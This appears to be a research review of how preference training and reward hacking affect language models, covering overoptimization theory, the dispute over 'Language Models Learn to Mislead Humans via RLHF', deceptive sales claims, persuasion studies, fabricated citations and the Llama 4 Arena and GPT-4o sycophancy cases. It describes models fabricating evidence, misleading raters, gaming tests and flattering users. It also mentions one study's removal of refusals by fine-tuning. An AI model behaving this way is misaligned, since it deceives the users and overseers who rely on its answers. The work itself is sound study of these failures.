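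This experiment treats the gold model's scores as the truth, so the fall in those scores comes entirely from the proxy's failure to match the gold model. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that the set-up leaves out the difference between what human raters choose and what they actually want. If the gold model had learned a bias toward length from the choices of InstructGPT's contractors, its scores would reward length too, and true quality could peak earlier than the gold score.

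### The same pattern in newer systems

Overoptimization also occurs without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) examined methods such as DPO, which train directly on votes, and measured quality by GPT-4's judgments. Quality again followed the curve that Gao and colleagues found for reinforcement learning. Correcting for length changed the trade-off between KL and quality but did not stop overoptimization and may have made it worse.

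Rewards based on written criteria can fail in the same way. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on medical questions. Each question had a rubric, a list of criteria that a cheap language model checked one by one. Every 20 steps, both this judge and a stronger one graded the model's answers to a separate set of questions. The stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% near step 240 and fell to about 28% by step 600, while the training judge's score climbed to 72%. On science questions, the stronger judge's score fell much further, from 67.5% to about 46%.

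Yang and colleagues argue that a fixed bias in either judge can't explain why the two curves separate. A judge that was always five points too harsh would lower the whole curve without making it turn down. They acknowledge that a stronger judge whose errors changed with the policy's style could produce a false decline. But they also found that the policy's later answers were more uniform and template-like, which supports their reading. Scoring a random half of the criteria at each step reduced the fall in science from 21.5 points to 16.4.

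Quality doesn't always rise before it falls. *Better Call Reward* (2026) follows a legal reasoning model whose accuracy on 84 test questions fell from 50% at step 15 to 44% at step 30 and 33% at step 45, while the proxy reward rose. On a set of 320 questions, training turned 141 correct results wrong and only 4 wrong results correct. The answers became 86 words longer on average, with more citations and legal jargon. The paper describes the behavior as strategic abstention, so some of the lost accuracy may come from the model declining to answer.

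Optimizing an imperfect reward doesn't necessarily reduce quality. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) cites an analysis by Khalaf and colleagues in which quality can also improve steadily, or fall and then recover, depending on the conditions. For example, if a reward model scores every answer five points too high, the ranking stays correct and best-of-n still picks the best answer. The effect depends on whether the error is larger for the answers that optimization favors.

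Shapira and colleagues tested this directly for agreement with false beliefs. For each prompt, they had reward models score 64 answers that endorsed the user's mistake and 64 that corrected it. The endorsing answers scored higher on average on 30% to 40% of prompts. As n grew, best-of-n selection made the model agree with the mistake more often on those prompts and correct it more often on the rest.

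### When a KL penalty protects the true reward

Whether the KL penalty can prevent harm from reward errors depends partly on how common very large errors are. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) writes the proxy reward as the true reward plus an error. The title refers to Goodhart's law, the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

An error is light-tailed if the chance of a large value falls at least as fast as an exponential curve, and heavy-tailed if it falls more slowly. Suppose that, under the starting policy, an error of t or more has a probability of 1/t², which is a heavy tail. A new policy could produce such answers with a probability of 1/t and otherwise behave as before. This adds at least about one point to the average reward, since t × 1/t = 1, and costs a KL of roughly

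(1/t) × log t

The KL divergence is 0.007 for t = 1,000 and 0.00001 for t = 1,000,000. The policy gains the same reward for almost no penalty, and nearly all its answers are unchanged, so the true reward barely changes. With a light tail, such as a probability of exp(−t), the same change produces a KL divergence of about 1 however large t is.

Kwa and colleagues proved that when the error in the proxy reward is heavy-tailed, a policy can have arbitrarily high proxy reward with almost no KL divergence from the starting policy and no more true reward. If the error and the true reward are independent and both light-tailed, and the true reward has no upper limit, the optimal policy's true reward grows without limit as the KL penalty weight β shrinks.

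The researchers tested two reward models and found that the scores looked mostly light-tailed. They also searched for text strings with extreme rewards. Using the best one in 1% of answers would have produced a KL divergence of about 13 and raised the average reward by less than 0.03. These results are reassuring about this particular failure, although the models were small and date from 2023 or earlier. The researchers add that independence probably fails in practice. It fails in the length example whenever longer answers contain more mistakes.

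Other theoretical work separates optimization that stops helping from optimization that does damage. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) call these the weak and strong forms of Goodhart's law. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, they prove that the tail of the error distribution determines which form occurs in their setting. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) shows that the link between error and quality also matters, so a light tail alone does not rule out damage. In one of its examples, large errors tend to come with low quality, and a lighter tail makes quality fall faster.

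A different penalty can close the loophole for heavy tails. In *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) replace KL with Rényi divergence, which gives a larger penalty for making a very rare answer much more likely. In the example above, one version of this penalty is about 0.69 for both values of t, so the policy can no longer use the trick with almost no penalty. They proved that this kind of penalty keeps the reward finite for a broad class of heavy-tailed rewards. It limits extreme scores, but a policy can still drift towards answers that are three times as long.

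In the experiments by Gao and colleagues, the ordinary KL penalty worked much like stopping training early. It did not measurably improve the gold score at a given KL, though they caution that this may depend on their training settings. In the benchmark of *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a standard method that guards against the worst case reached a lower peak gold score than ordinary PPO.

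### How much must come from outside the votes

Stopping optimization early helps only if the developer knows when to stop. The proxy reward can't show this because it keeps rising after quality has peaked. More votes from the same people can't show it either if the votes have the same bias, so the developer needs another way to measure quality.

Occasional checks may be enough when optimization is light. Best-of-4 sampling makes any given answer at most four times as likely as before, whatever errors the reward contains. A developer who checks separate samples of answers from before and after optimization needs about 50 answers in each to detect a 20-point fall in the percentage that are correct, and about 2,000 in each to detect a 3-point fall.

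When optimization is stronger, developers need to change the reward itself as well as check the results. They can collect new labels on the policy's latest answers and retrain the reward model. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) found that this reduced overoptimization in simulations, with little further gain after three rounds. But in those simulations a gold model supplied correct labels every time. Human voters who favor length would favor it in every round, so new labels would correct the reward model's errors in predicting their votes but preserve their bias toward length.

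Arena's voters already punish large errors, so outside information would help most with small ones. A developer who trains heavily on their votes needs another way to distinguish a 7/10 answer from a 10/10 one.

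## Whether preference training makes wrong answers more convincing

Training that makes mistakes look right does more damage than training that makes answers longer, because people stop catching the mistakes, whereas extra length may only waste their time. Training on votes could plausibly make mistakes harder to catch, since Hosking and colleagues found that crowdworkers miss more errors in assertive answers, and reward models also score confident wording higher. The best-known experiment on the question found this effect, but another team later found serious problems in how the experiment's models were trained.

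### The experiment

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, used two tasks with known right answers to compare people's judgments with the truth. The first was QuALITY, a set of questions about passages of about 5,000 tokens. For each question, the researchers kept only the correct option and the most tempting wrong one. A 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model had to pick an option and argue for it. The second task was APPS, a set of programming problems with an average of 34 unit tests each. A 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek-Coder model wrote programs, which counted as correct only if they passed every test.

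Both models first learned from examples and then went through RLHF with PPO. For the reading task, the researchers tried two reward models, one trained on 38,716 Arena votes and the other on people's judgments of answers and arguments about QuALITY passages.

For programming, the researchers had too few human judgments to train a reward model, so they designed a reward to imitate a hurried rater. Because raters in a pilot wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, the researchers rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests in the benchmark. This reward correlated with raters' verdicts at 0.59, close to the 0.63 correlation between raters.

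Thirty-five experienced readers hired through a freelancing site then judged the reading answers, and ten engineering and computer science students judged the programs. Neither group knew whether an answer came from the model before or after RLHF. The readers had the passage and three minutes per answer, while the students had ten minutes per program and could run it on their own tests. Both groups earned more for correct verdicts.

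| Task and reward | Change in approval | Raters' error rate | Wrong answers that raters accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, Arena votes | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Reading, task-specific judgments | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programming, two easy tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed in any of the three cases. The last column covers only questions the model got wrong both before and after RLHF, roughly 100 in each case, so a change in the questions can't explain the increase.

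In programming, approval and the raters' error rate both rose by about 14 points. If correctness stayed exactly the same, almost all the extra approvals must have gone to wrong programs. By the same reasoning, about nine-tenths of the extra approvals with Arena votes went to wrong answers. With the task-specific reward, the error rate rose much more than approval, so raters must also have rejected more correct answers.

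Raters put in as much effort as before. They spent the full three minutes on reading-comprehension answers from both versions of the model, and slightly longer on programs written after RLHF than on those written before it (558 seconds against 540). Error rates rose for 71% to 90% of raters, depending on the task and reward, so the result isn't due to a few gullible people.

### How wrong answers won approval

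The reading model made up evidence both before and after RLHF, but the evidence it made up afterward was more relevant and more detailed. In one case it defended a wrong answer about open-access journals with made-up statistics, and the rater cited them as a reason to agree. It also picked out real sentences from the passage that seemed to support a wrong answer, which could mislead even a rater who looked them up.

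The arguments also became more consistent. Before RLHF, the model sometimes began by defending one option and ended by defending the other, which raters easily noticed. After RLHF, it usually defended the same option throughout, and the gaps in its logic were harder to spot.

When the model wrote wrong programs before RLHF, they typically failed the first test a rater tried, but after RLHF they often passed all three to five of the rater's tests. One program written after RLHF passed every test the raters wrote but only 26.8% of the benchmark's tests, while the earlier model's program for the same problem passed 58.3% of them. The later programs also had fewer helper functions and more tangled logic, so raters found it hard to locate errors by reading the code and had to rely on their own simple tests.

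Wen and colleagues also trained models with a reward for correctness, given for choosing the right option or writing a program that passed every test. Correctness improved, and raters' acceptance of wrong answers rose much less than under the imperfect reward. The rest of the method was the same, which suggests that the imperfect reward caused the problem. Raters often marked these models' reading answers "unsure", because the correctness reward ignored the explanation and so didn't train the models to make it convincing.

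### What the critics found in the code

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, had meant to build on this work. They ran the original code for the reading task with the Arena-vote reward, and at first they also found that the proxy reward rose while correctness fell slightly. But they noticed that the trained models each chose a single letter, either A or B, in about 98% of answers. Even before RLHF, the original model chose B 88.5% of the time, so it was evidently not basing its answers on the stories.

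The cause was in the code, which gave the reward model the question, the two options and the model's argument, but not the story. The policy saw only the beginning of the story, because the code cut it to fit a limit of 482 tokens. GPT-4o compared the full and shortened stories and judged that about 86% to 88% of the shortened ones lacked enough information to determine the answer.

A policy that answered the remaining 12% or so perfectly and guessed on the rest would be right about 56% of the time. Since the original model was already right about 52% of the time, RLHF had almost no room to improve correctness. The design of the reading experiment therefore partly explains why approval rose without correctness.

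Chandna and colleagues then gave the full story to both the policy and the reward model. Llama 2 can take in only 4,096 tokens, so they switched to Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters. They also had the policy reason before choosing an option, and rewrote the reward model's instructions to emphasize evidence and to distrust quotations that did not match the story. In a third run, they kept the new model and instructions but cut the story again and removed it from the reward model's input.

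| Model and instructions | Story | Accuracy after RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, original | Cut short for the policy, missing for the reward model | About 50% |
| Llama 3.1, new | Cut short for the policy, missing for the reward model | Close to chance |
| Llama 3.1, new | Complete for both | 72% |

In the run with complete stories, accuracy started at 49%, no better than guessing, which suggests that the model was poorly prepared for the task. Chandna and colleagues attribute this to limited training on examples beforehand. Some of the 23-point gain may therefore come from learning to finish answers in the required format. But learning the format can't by itself raise accuracy to 72%, and accuracy stayed near chance in the run without complete stories, so most of the gain must depend on having the story.

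The same comparison undercuts one of the critics' claims. They define reward hacking as the proxy reward rising while correctness falls, and they attribute the original reward hacking "entirely" to the missing information. Yet when they removed the information again, the reward hacking did not return. The newer model or the new instructions must have made a difference too, but the critics did not test those two changes separately. They argue that either explanation would show that the original result is fragile.

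The critics' definition is also narrower than the concern Wen and colleagues raised. If the proxy reward rises while accuracy stays at chance, the policy may be arguing more convincingly for answers that are no more correct. People might then accept more wrong answers even though accuracy has not fallen. Only human raters could show whether this happened, and the critics did not repeat the human study.

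The critics also did not rerun the reading task with the task-specific reward model, although its input lacked the story too, or retrain the programming model. Each reading run took eight large GPUs about three days, which was a strain on an academic budget. In the code for the programming task, they found that a length limit cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and that programs were limited to 384 tokens. The limit on programs may have encouraged dense, unreadable code, but the critics doubted that these problems accounted for most of the effect. The rise in acceptance of wrong programs is therefore the original result least affected by their criticism.

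### The argument over realism

According to Chandna and colleagues, Wen's team regards the missing information as part of the design. The team replied that people don't have time to check a long document for every answer, so a reward model without the document simulates realistic supervision. It added that earlier debate experiments on QuALITY also withheld the passage from judges. It defended the shortened stories by saying that popular training software often cuts long inputs, and that many companies can't afford the computing power to avoid this. The team still calls the behavior unintended because nobody instructed or trained the models to deceive people, but it accepts that intention is a matter of degree.

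The point about time has some merit. A 5,000-token passage contains about 3,700 words, and someone reading 250 words a minute gets through only a fifth of it in three minutes. But a rater who has the passage can still search it for a suspicious quotation, which the reward model could not do.

The comparison with debate experiments is weaker. The 2025 paper *Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization* uses the usual arrangement, in which two models read the text and argue for opposite answers while the judge reads only the debate. If one model invents a quotation, its opponent can point this out. Some of the earlier experiments also used a tool that marked which quotations appeared in the text. The reward models in the RLHF experiment had neither safeguard, and their policy had read only a fragment of the story.

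The shortened stories are the hardest part to defend, because someone building a model to answer questions about a document would normally make sure it received the full document. Other developers may make the same mistake. But the original paper presented its method as a standard RLHF pipeline and mentioned neither restriction, so readers could not judge how much the restrictions mattered.

Chandna and colleagues agree that optimizing for human approval creates an incentive to mislead, and they say this incentive has affected released systems that companies trained on user feedback. They dispute whether this experiment shows how strong the effect is when paid annotators give feedback under ordinary conditions.

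### What a judge needs in order to reward truth

The two teams' reading experiments fit together best if the important factor is what the judge can check. The judge can be a person, a reward model or a language model that grades answers. If nothing in the judge's input distinguishes a true answer from a false one, the true answer gets no extra reward for being true, and optimization can only favor the better-presented one.

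Suppose a policy gives right and wrong answers equally often and supports each kind with a convincing argument half the time. If a convincing argument adds 0.5 logits to an answer's reward, then at β = 0.25 the optimal policy multiplies the odds of a convincing argument by exp(0.5/0.25), or about 7.4, so 88% of answers are convincing. If the judge can't tell right from wrong, half the answers are still wrong, and the share that are both wrong and convincing rises from 25% to 44%.

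Suppose the judge has the evidence and scores right answers one logit higher. The odds of a right answer rise by a factor of exp(1/0.25), or about 55, so fewer than 2% of answers are wrong. The arguments become just as convincing as before, but most of them now support true answers.

In this made-up example, a judge without evidence leaves accuracy unchanged. Accuracy falls only if wrong answers are easier to argue for, perhaps because an invented quotation can fit the argument better than a real one. This may be why the critics' run without complete stories stayed near chance instead of getting worse.

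Many preference votes fall between these extremes. Someone who asks Arena to summarize a pasted article has the evidence at hand, while someone who asks about an unfamiliar drug sees only the two answers unless they look it up. A reward model without the story is therefore more like a voter on an unfamiliar subject than a person checking a document.

A judge also has to use the evidence well. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) compares judges that receive different kinds of argument about an answer, and concludes that the main bottleneck is the judge's ability to verify. On ARC, a set of puzzles in which the solver works out how one grid of colored squares turns into another, a one-sided explanation helped judges recognize correct solutions but also made them too ready to accept wrong ones. An opening statement from a critic made them more skeptical. Some judges that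 rarely solved the puzzles themselves could still verify a solution when the argument gave them something specific to check.

Even a better judge makes errors that training can exploit. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* compares a weak and a strong language model as the judge during training on medical and science questions. In this 2026 experiment, the weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, agreed with a panel of reference judges 76% to 82% of the time, and the strong one, GPT-OSS-120B, agreed 92% of the time. With the strong judge, the training reward stayed close to the panel's score. But when the strong judge newly credited an answer with meeting a criterion, the panel disagreed in 15% to 21% of medical cases and 19% to 28% of science cases.

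### When the model knows the facts but the user doesn't

The critics' objection about shortened stories does not apply to a later experiment in which the assistant had the relevant facts. *Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) simulated an online shop where an assistant helps a customer choose a product. The customer can see only the price. The assistant has a table of the product's features, in which the feature the customer wants may be present, absent or unlisted.

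The researchers tested a Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters before and after RLHF aimed at immediate user satisfaction. The table shows how often the model told the customer that the product had the feature.

| What the assistant's table showed | Before RLHF | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Feature present | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| Feature unlisted | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| Feature absent | 11.8% | 67.9% |

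Each case was equally common in the test, so before RLHF, a customer who was told that the product had the feature could be about 73% sure that the table confirmed it. After RLHF, the customer could be only 39% sure.

Liang and colleagues also tested whether the model had become confused about the facts. They asked it a multiple-choice question about each statement and took the probability it gave to the statement being true, p, as its belief. With y as 1 if the model asserted the statement to the customer and 0 if it did not, they calculated

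Bullshit Index = 1 − |correlation between p and y|

The index is 0 when the model's claims follow its beliefs perfectly, and 1 when the two are unrelated. It rose by about 0.29 after RLHF. The model could often still give the right answer when asked directly, but its claims to customers depended less on that answer.

The researchers also estimated how much each misleading tactic reduced the value of the customer's choice, based on the decisions evaluators made after talking to the assistant. The loss linked to paltering, which means saying something true in order to mislead, rose from 0.49 to 0.89 on their scale. Paltering is especially hard to catch by fact-checking because each statement is accurate.

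This is good evidence that RLHF can increase false claims even when the model has access to the truth. It is less informative about ordinary preference training, because the reward measured customers' satisfaction before they could find out what the product was like. The models were also small, and another language model classified their claims. On two other benchmarks, which covered a wider range of advice and political questions, four kinds of misleading language increased by only about 4 to 10 points, compared with 27 to 58 points in the shop experiment.

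### Training for persuasion on purpose

Other researchers have measured persuasion directly, by asking people for their opinions before and after they read a model's writing or talk to it. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, had 76,977 British adults discuss political issues with models that tried to change their minds. The researchers trained a reward model on 56,283 conversations to predict how much each reply would shift a person's view. They had models write at least 12 replies at every turn and sent the one with the highest predicted effect.

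Choosing the best of 12 replies for persuasiveness moved opinions by an extra 2.3 percentage points with two open Llama models. For the smaller one, the total effect rose from about 6 points to 9. The gain was only about 0.6 points for more advanced models such as GPT-4.5. This selection is fairly light optimization, with a KL divergence of about 1.6, so a modest push towards persuasion can measurably shift people's opinions.

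Hackenburg and colleagues also checked 466,769 factual claims from the conversations and found that the methods that made models more persuasive systematically made them less accurate. The most persuasive models tended to give a lot of information. One version of GPT-4o made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation when instructed to rely on facts and evidence, and fewer than 10 under other instructions. A participant in a nine-minute chat could not check them all. But the researchers deliberately rewarded persuasion, whereas ordinary voters also penalize errors they notice.

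A smaller experiment found no benefit from preference training. Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues (2026), in *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion*, divided 835 Americans into five groups that read texts on ten political issues. Three groups read texts from versions of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. The researchers first trained this model on conspiracy websites, which stopped it from refusing to write persuasive texts. Further training on examples of persuasive arguments increased attitude change by 0.30 standard deviations. A final stage, which used a method similar to DPO on pairs of more and less persuasive arguments, added only 0.03.

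With about 167 people per group, the experiment could easily have missed a further effect of 0.1 or 0.2. Its findings were also the reverse of Hackenburg and colleagues' findings for their open models, where a reward model helped and training on successful examples made no clear difference. The result therefore depends on the method and data, and preference training doesn't automatically make a model more persuasive. Dalmiere and colleagues measured only attitude change, so their results don't show whether the texts became less accurate.

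### Fake citations at each stage of training

In *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, Naboulsi (2026) traced one of the tactics from the reading experiment, made-up evidence, through ordinary training. The study covered three families of open models with 8 to 70 billion parameters. Each family had four versions: the original text predictor, one trained on example answers, one that had also gone through DPO, and the final release. All of them answered 900 questions about law, science and medicine, and Naboulsi used databases and a language model to check whether the works they cited existed and supported their claims.

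On questions about real but little-cited works, the estimated chance that an answer contained a fabricated or misused citation rose from 4.8% for the original models to 56.7% for the final ones. Most of the increase came from training on example answers, before DPO, and the rate then leveled off. This is evidence against preference training as the main cause in these model families. The original models' rate was low partly because they seldom cited anything.

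Preference training with DPO further raised the average number of citations per answer, by more than half in each family. Naboulsi then trained a simple preference model on surface features of citations, with no information about whether the cited works existed. It scored the DPO-trained models' answers higher 86% of the time, mainly because they contained more citations. A voter who takes a list of sources as a sign of quality would favor the same answers.

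Asking for sources raised the estimated fabrication rate of the trained models from 34% to 74%, but lowered that of the original models from 9% to under 1%. Ordinary instruction-following could explain this difference, since a model that has learned to follow instructions will supply citations when asked, even if it can't produce real ones. Naboulsi's answer to whether reward hacking is to blame is "possibly, but not proven", because the study did not change the reward during training.

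None of the later experiments settles the original dispute, because none both varied the judge's access to evidence during ordinary preference training and had people judge the resulting answers. A direct test would train two copies of a policy that has the full document, one with a reward model that also has the document and one with a reward model that doesn't. Raters could then judge answers from both copies without knowing which copy wrote them, and researchers could compare how often the raters accepted wrong answers from each copy.

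## Cases from released models

In an experiment, researchers can test the effect of a reward by training one model with it and another without it. Companies rarely publish enough about their products to allow such a comparison. But in three cases from 2025 and 2026, Meta and OpenAI disclosed part of what happened, and users and outside researchers found out some of the rest.

### Llama 4 Maverick

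On April 5, 2025, Meta released Llama 4 Maverick, a model anyone can download. Meta's *The Llama 4 herd* (2025) advertised a score of 1417 on Arena for an "experimental chat version". The score put Maverick second, below Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and above OpenAI's GPT-4o, according to The Verge's *Meta got caught gaming AI benchmarks* (2025).

People could not download the version that earned this score. Researchers realized this from Meta's documentation, which described the Arena version as "optimized for conversationality". Several testers had also found that Maverick did much better on Arena than elsewhere. Arena then added the downloadable version, which ranked 32nd by April 12, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025).

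A Meta spokesperson told The Verge that "we experiment with all types of custom variants" and that the chat version "also performs well on LMArena". Meta had not broken an explicit rule, but Arena said that Meta's interpretation of its policy "did not match what we expect from model providers", in a statement that Willison reproduced. Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, later told the *Financial Times* that "results were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks, according to The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*.

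Arena also published more than 2,000 of the tuned version's battles. Its answers were consistently longer and more heavily formatted than its opponents', with frequent emoticons. When Arena adjusted its ranking for length and formatting, the tuned version fell from second place to fifth, still far above the released version at 32nd. Those features probably explain only part of its lead. Voters may also have liked its tone or found its answers more useful.

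Someone would have to check the answers in the published battles to learn how often the winning ones were wrong. A journalist who read some of the battles for Beebom's *Meta Under Fire for Manipulating Llama 4 Benchmark* found that users consistently preferred Maverick's "often incorrect and overly verbose responses". The article gives no counts, so this is an impression, much like Surge AI's.

Tests with known answers suggest that the released Maverick was competent but not among the very best models. Epoch AI's *Llama 4 Maverick* ranks it 15th of 101 models at its release on an index that combines benchmark scores. The testing company Artificial Analysis put it ahead of Claude 3.7 Sonnet and behind a recent version of DeepSeek V3. Its 32nd place on Arena isn't strong evidence of weakness. The Decoder points out that many models' scores there were very close, and that Claude 3.7 Sonnet ranked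 below the older Qwen 2.5.

Scores on multiple-choice tests can also depend on surface features. Artificial Analysis at first gave no credit for answers in the form "The best answer is A". When it began to accept them, the score of Meta's smaller Llama 4 model, Scout, rose from 36 to 43.

Maverick's large weakness with long texts was almost impossible to find by voting. When the website Fiction.live tested models with questions about stories, Maverick answered 28.1% correctly at 120,000 tokens of text, compared with 90.6% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Arena limited prompts to 12,000 characters at the time, or roughly 3,000 tokens, so no visitor could have pasted in a story of that length. Some of the gap may have been temporary, since Meta blamed early reports of uneven quality on services that had not yet set the model up properly.

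The case shows that two versions of one model can rank 30 places apart in voters' preferences. Nobody published a comparison of the two versions' accuracy, so the case doesn't show that the tuned version was less accurate. Meta's statements also don't explain how it tuned the chat version. Meta could have tuned it with or without training on votes.

### Choosing among 27 variants

Meta had also tested many other models on the site. For *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) collected about 5,800 random battles between January and March 2025 and asked each anonymous model who had made it. They attributed 27 private variants to Meta, 10 to Google and none to academic laboratories. They found another 16 from Meta on Arena's separate ranking for image tasks, or 43 in total. Models can be wrong about who made them, so the counts are approximate, but Arena didn't dispute them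 in its published reply. Cohere, whose researchers led the study, sells competing models.

Singh and colleagues argue that a company which tests many variants and publishes only the best score gets an inflated score. With M variants, the expected value of the highest measured score is greater than that of any one of them:

average of max(score₁, …, score_M) > average of score₁

This is true even if the variants are identical, because each score contains some luck. If the variants differ, the highest score also reflects a real difference in how much voters like them.

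On Arena's scale, one logit is about 174 points, so a score based on n votes against equally popular opponents has a standard error of about 174 × 2/√n points. That is 11 points for 1,000 votes and 6 for 3,000. The table shows how far the luckiest of several identical variants is expected to score above their true score.

| Identical variants | 1,000 votes each | 3,000 votes each |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 points | 4 points |
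| 10 | 17 points | 10 points |
| 27 | 22 points | 13 points |
| 50 | 25 points | 14 points |

Arena replied that its own simulation gave a similar figure, a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes. Singh and colleagues had reported much larger gains from a simulation, though a May 2025 version of their paper gives about 100 points for 10 variants in one place and about 50 points for 20 in another. In its technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, Arena objects that these results depend entirely on how much the researchers assumed the variants' scores would vary. The objection is sound, because a gain of 100 points from 10 variants requires scores with a standard deviation of about 65 points, several times what luck alone would produce.

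Singh and colleagues also tried the strategy on the real site. They entered two identical copies of a Cohere model, which scored 1052 and 1069. Four other models ranked between them, but as Arena pointed out, a 17-point difference could easily be chance at their sample sizes. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097. That gap is about twice its standard error, so it may well be real, though the researchers presented these as the lowest and highest scores for that model.

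Luck can still matter when the top models' scores are close. The 22 points in the table are more than half the 39-point gap between first and 22nd place in late November 2026. But the advantage disappears as new votes arrive. Arena introduced its preliminary label for such scores in September 2025, according to LMArena's *Leaderboard Changelog*.

Arena doesn't object to a real difference in popularity. It argues in its note that helping a company pick its best model is "part of a benchmark's job", and in its reply that any sizeable gain must come from "substantial model improvements". By that standard, whatever put the tuned Maverick so far above the released one was a substantial improvement. The argument works if votes measure what the company wants, but if they partly measure length and tone, testing more variants gives the company more chances to find one whose length and tone win votes.

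A company can also learn from the conversations it receives. Singh and colleagues trained three copies of a 7-billion-parameter model on the same number of examples, of which 0%, 30% or 70% came from Arena battles. They compared each with Llama 3.1 8B on 500 difficult prompts from Arena users.

| Share of training data from Arena | Win rate on Arena prompts | Accuracy on MMLU exam questions |
|---|---|---|
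| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate more than doubled while accuracy on exam questions fell slightly. Arena objects that GPT-4o chose the winners in this test, so the result doesn't establish that the win rate would rise with human voters. MMLU also tests different abilities from Arena's prompts, and a model could become more useful in conversation without learning more facts. Still, the experiment shows that a large improvement on Arena-style prompts need not carry over to other tests.

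Arena's rules now cover the switch Meta made. A company that wants a ranking for a model it has not yet fully released must confirm in writing that the tested and released versions are identical, and Arena removes the model from the ranking if they differ. But a company can still test many variants and release the one voters liked best.

### GPT-4o's flattery

Later that month, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT flatter users and agree with them more. The model told one user, "you just said something deep as hell without flinching", according to Futurism's *Flattening Flattery*. More seriously, OpenAI found that the updated model validated users' doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

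OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company trains its models with several rewards at once, covering correctness, safety, users' reactions and other qualities. The update it discusses added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. Unlike in a preference vote, the user rates a single answer without seeing an alternative, so someone who gives a flattering answer a thumbs-up may never have seen a more candid one.

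OpenAI believes that the update's changes together weakened the main reward, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". It doesn't give the weights, but a made-up example with two rewards shows how this can happen. Let

R = (1 − w) × main reward + w × thumbs reward

Suppose the main reward scores a candid answer 1 point above a flattering one, and the thumbs reward scores the flattering one 2 points higher. When w is 0.2, the candid answer leads by 0.8 − 0.4 = 0.4 points. When w is 0.4, the flattering one leads by 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2 points. With a β of 0.1, this increase in w moves the best policy from favoring the candid answer by 55 to 1 to favoring the flattering one by about 7 to 1. The main reward still scores the candid answer 1 point higher, but its weight is now too small to offset the thumbs reward.

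Before the release, OpenAI ran the update through its standard tests of mathematics, coding, safety and conversation, and the results generally looked good. It also gave the new version to a small number of users in an A/B test and compared their reactions with those of other users. The users who received the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers who tried the model by hand said it "felt" slightly off. None of OpenAI's required pre-release tests measured sycophancy, although some of its researchers were working on related problems. The company released the update because of the positive signals from users.

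The A/B test was not an independent check, because it measured thumbs ratings, which the training had rewarded, along with side-by-side preferences and how much people used ChatGPT. A good result could show that the training had made the model more popular, but not that its answers were better. The test also gave little information about effects that take longer to appear. In its first statement on the rollback, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction.

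The rollout began on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI could see from early use and feedback that something was wrong. It changed the model's hidden instructions that night as a temporary fix. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, and the restoration took about a day.

A later *New York Times* investigation gives a harsher account of the decision. It drew on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees, according to Slashdot's *How OpenAI Reacted When Some ChatGPT Users Lost Touch with Reality*. Users of the new version, which OpenAI called HH internally, came back to ChatGPT more often. According to The Decoder's summary of the investigation, *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions*, the team responsible for the model's tone found HH too sycophantic, but management released it anyway.

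This conflicts with OpenAI's statement that its hands-on testers had not explicitly flagged sycophancy. If the testers had only a vague sense of unease, OpenAI needed a better way to find out what was wrong, but if they had named the problem, it already had the information and gave more weight to the usage figures. In both accounts, people who examined the model had reservations, and OpenAI went with the data on users' reactions instead.

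The case is good evidence that users' approval can hide a serious fault, even from a company with a great deal of data. The evidence about the cause is weaker because OpenAI combined several changes in one update, including new ways of using ChatGPT's memory of past conversations and more recent data. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and didn't report results from removing only the thumbs reward.

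The April update probably also worsened an existing tendency. The Star's *What OpenAI did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (2025), a reprint of the *New York Times* investigation, reports that OpenAI's leaders had received many puzzling emails in March. People wrote that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had and was revealing mysteries of the universe to them.

### A liking for goblins

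The third case involves an unusual word, which was easier to track across models than flattery. After OpenAI released GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that it was oddly overfamiliar. The company looked into the model's verbal habits, and a safety researcher who had seen a few mentions of goblins and gremlins asked it to include those words. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the release, and "gremlin" by 52%. According to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), this didn't look especially alarming at the time.

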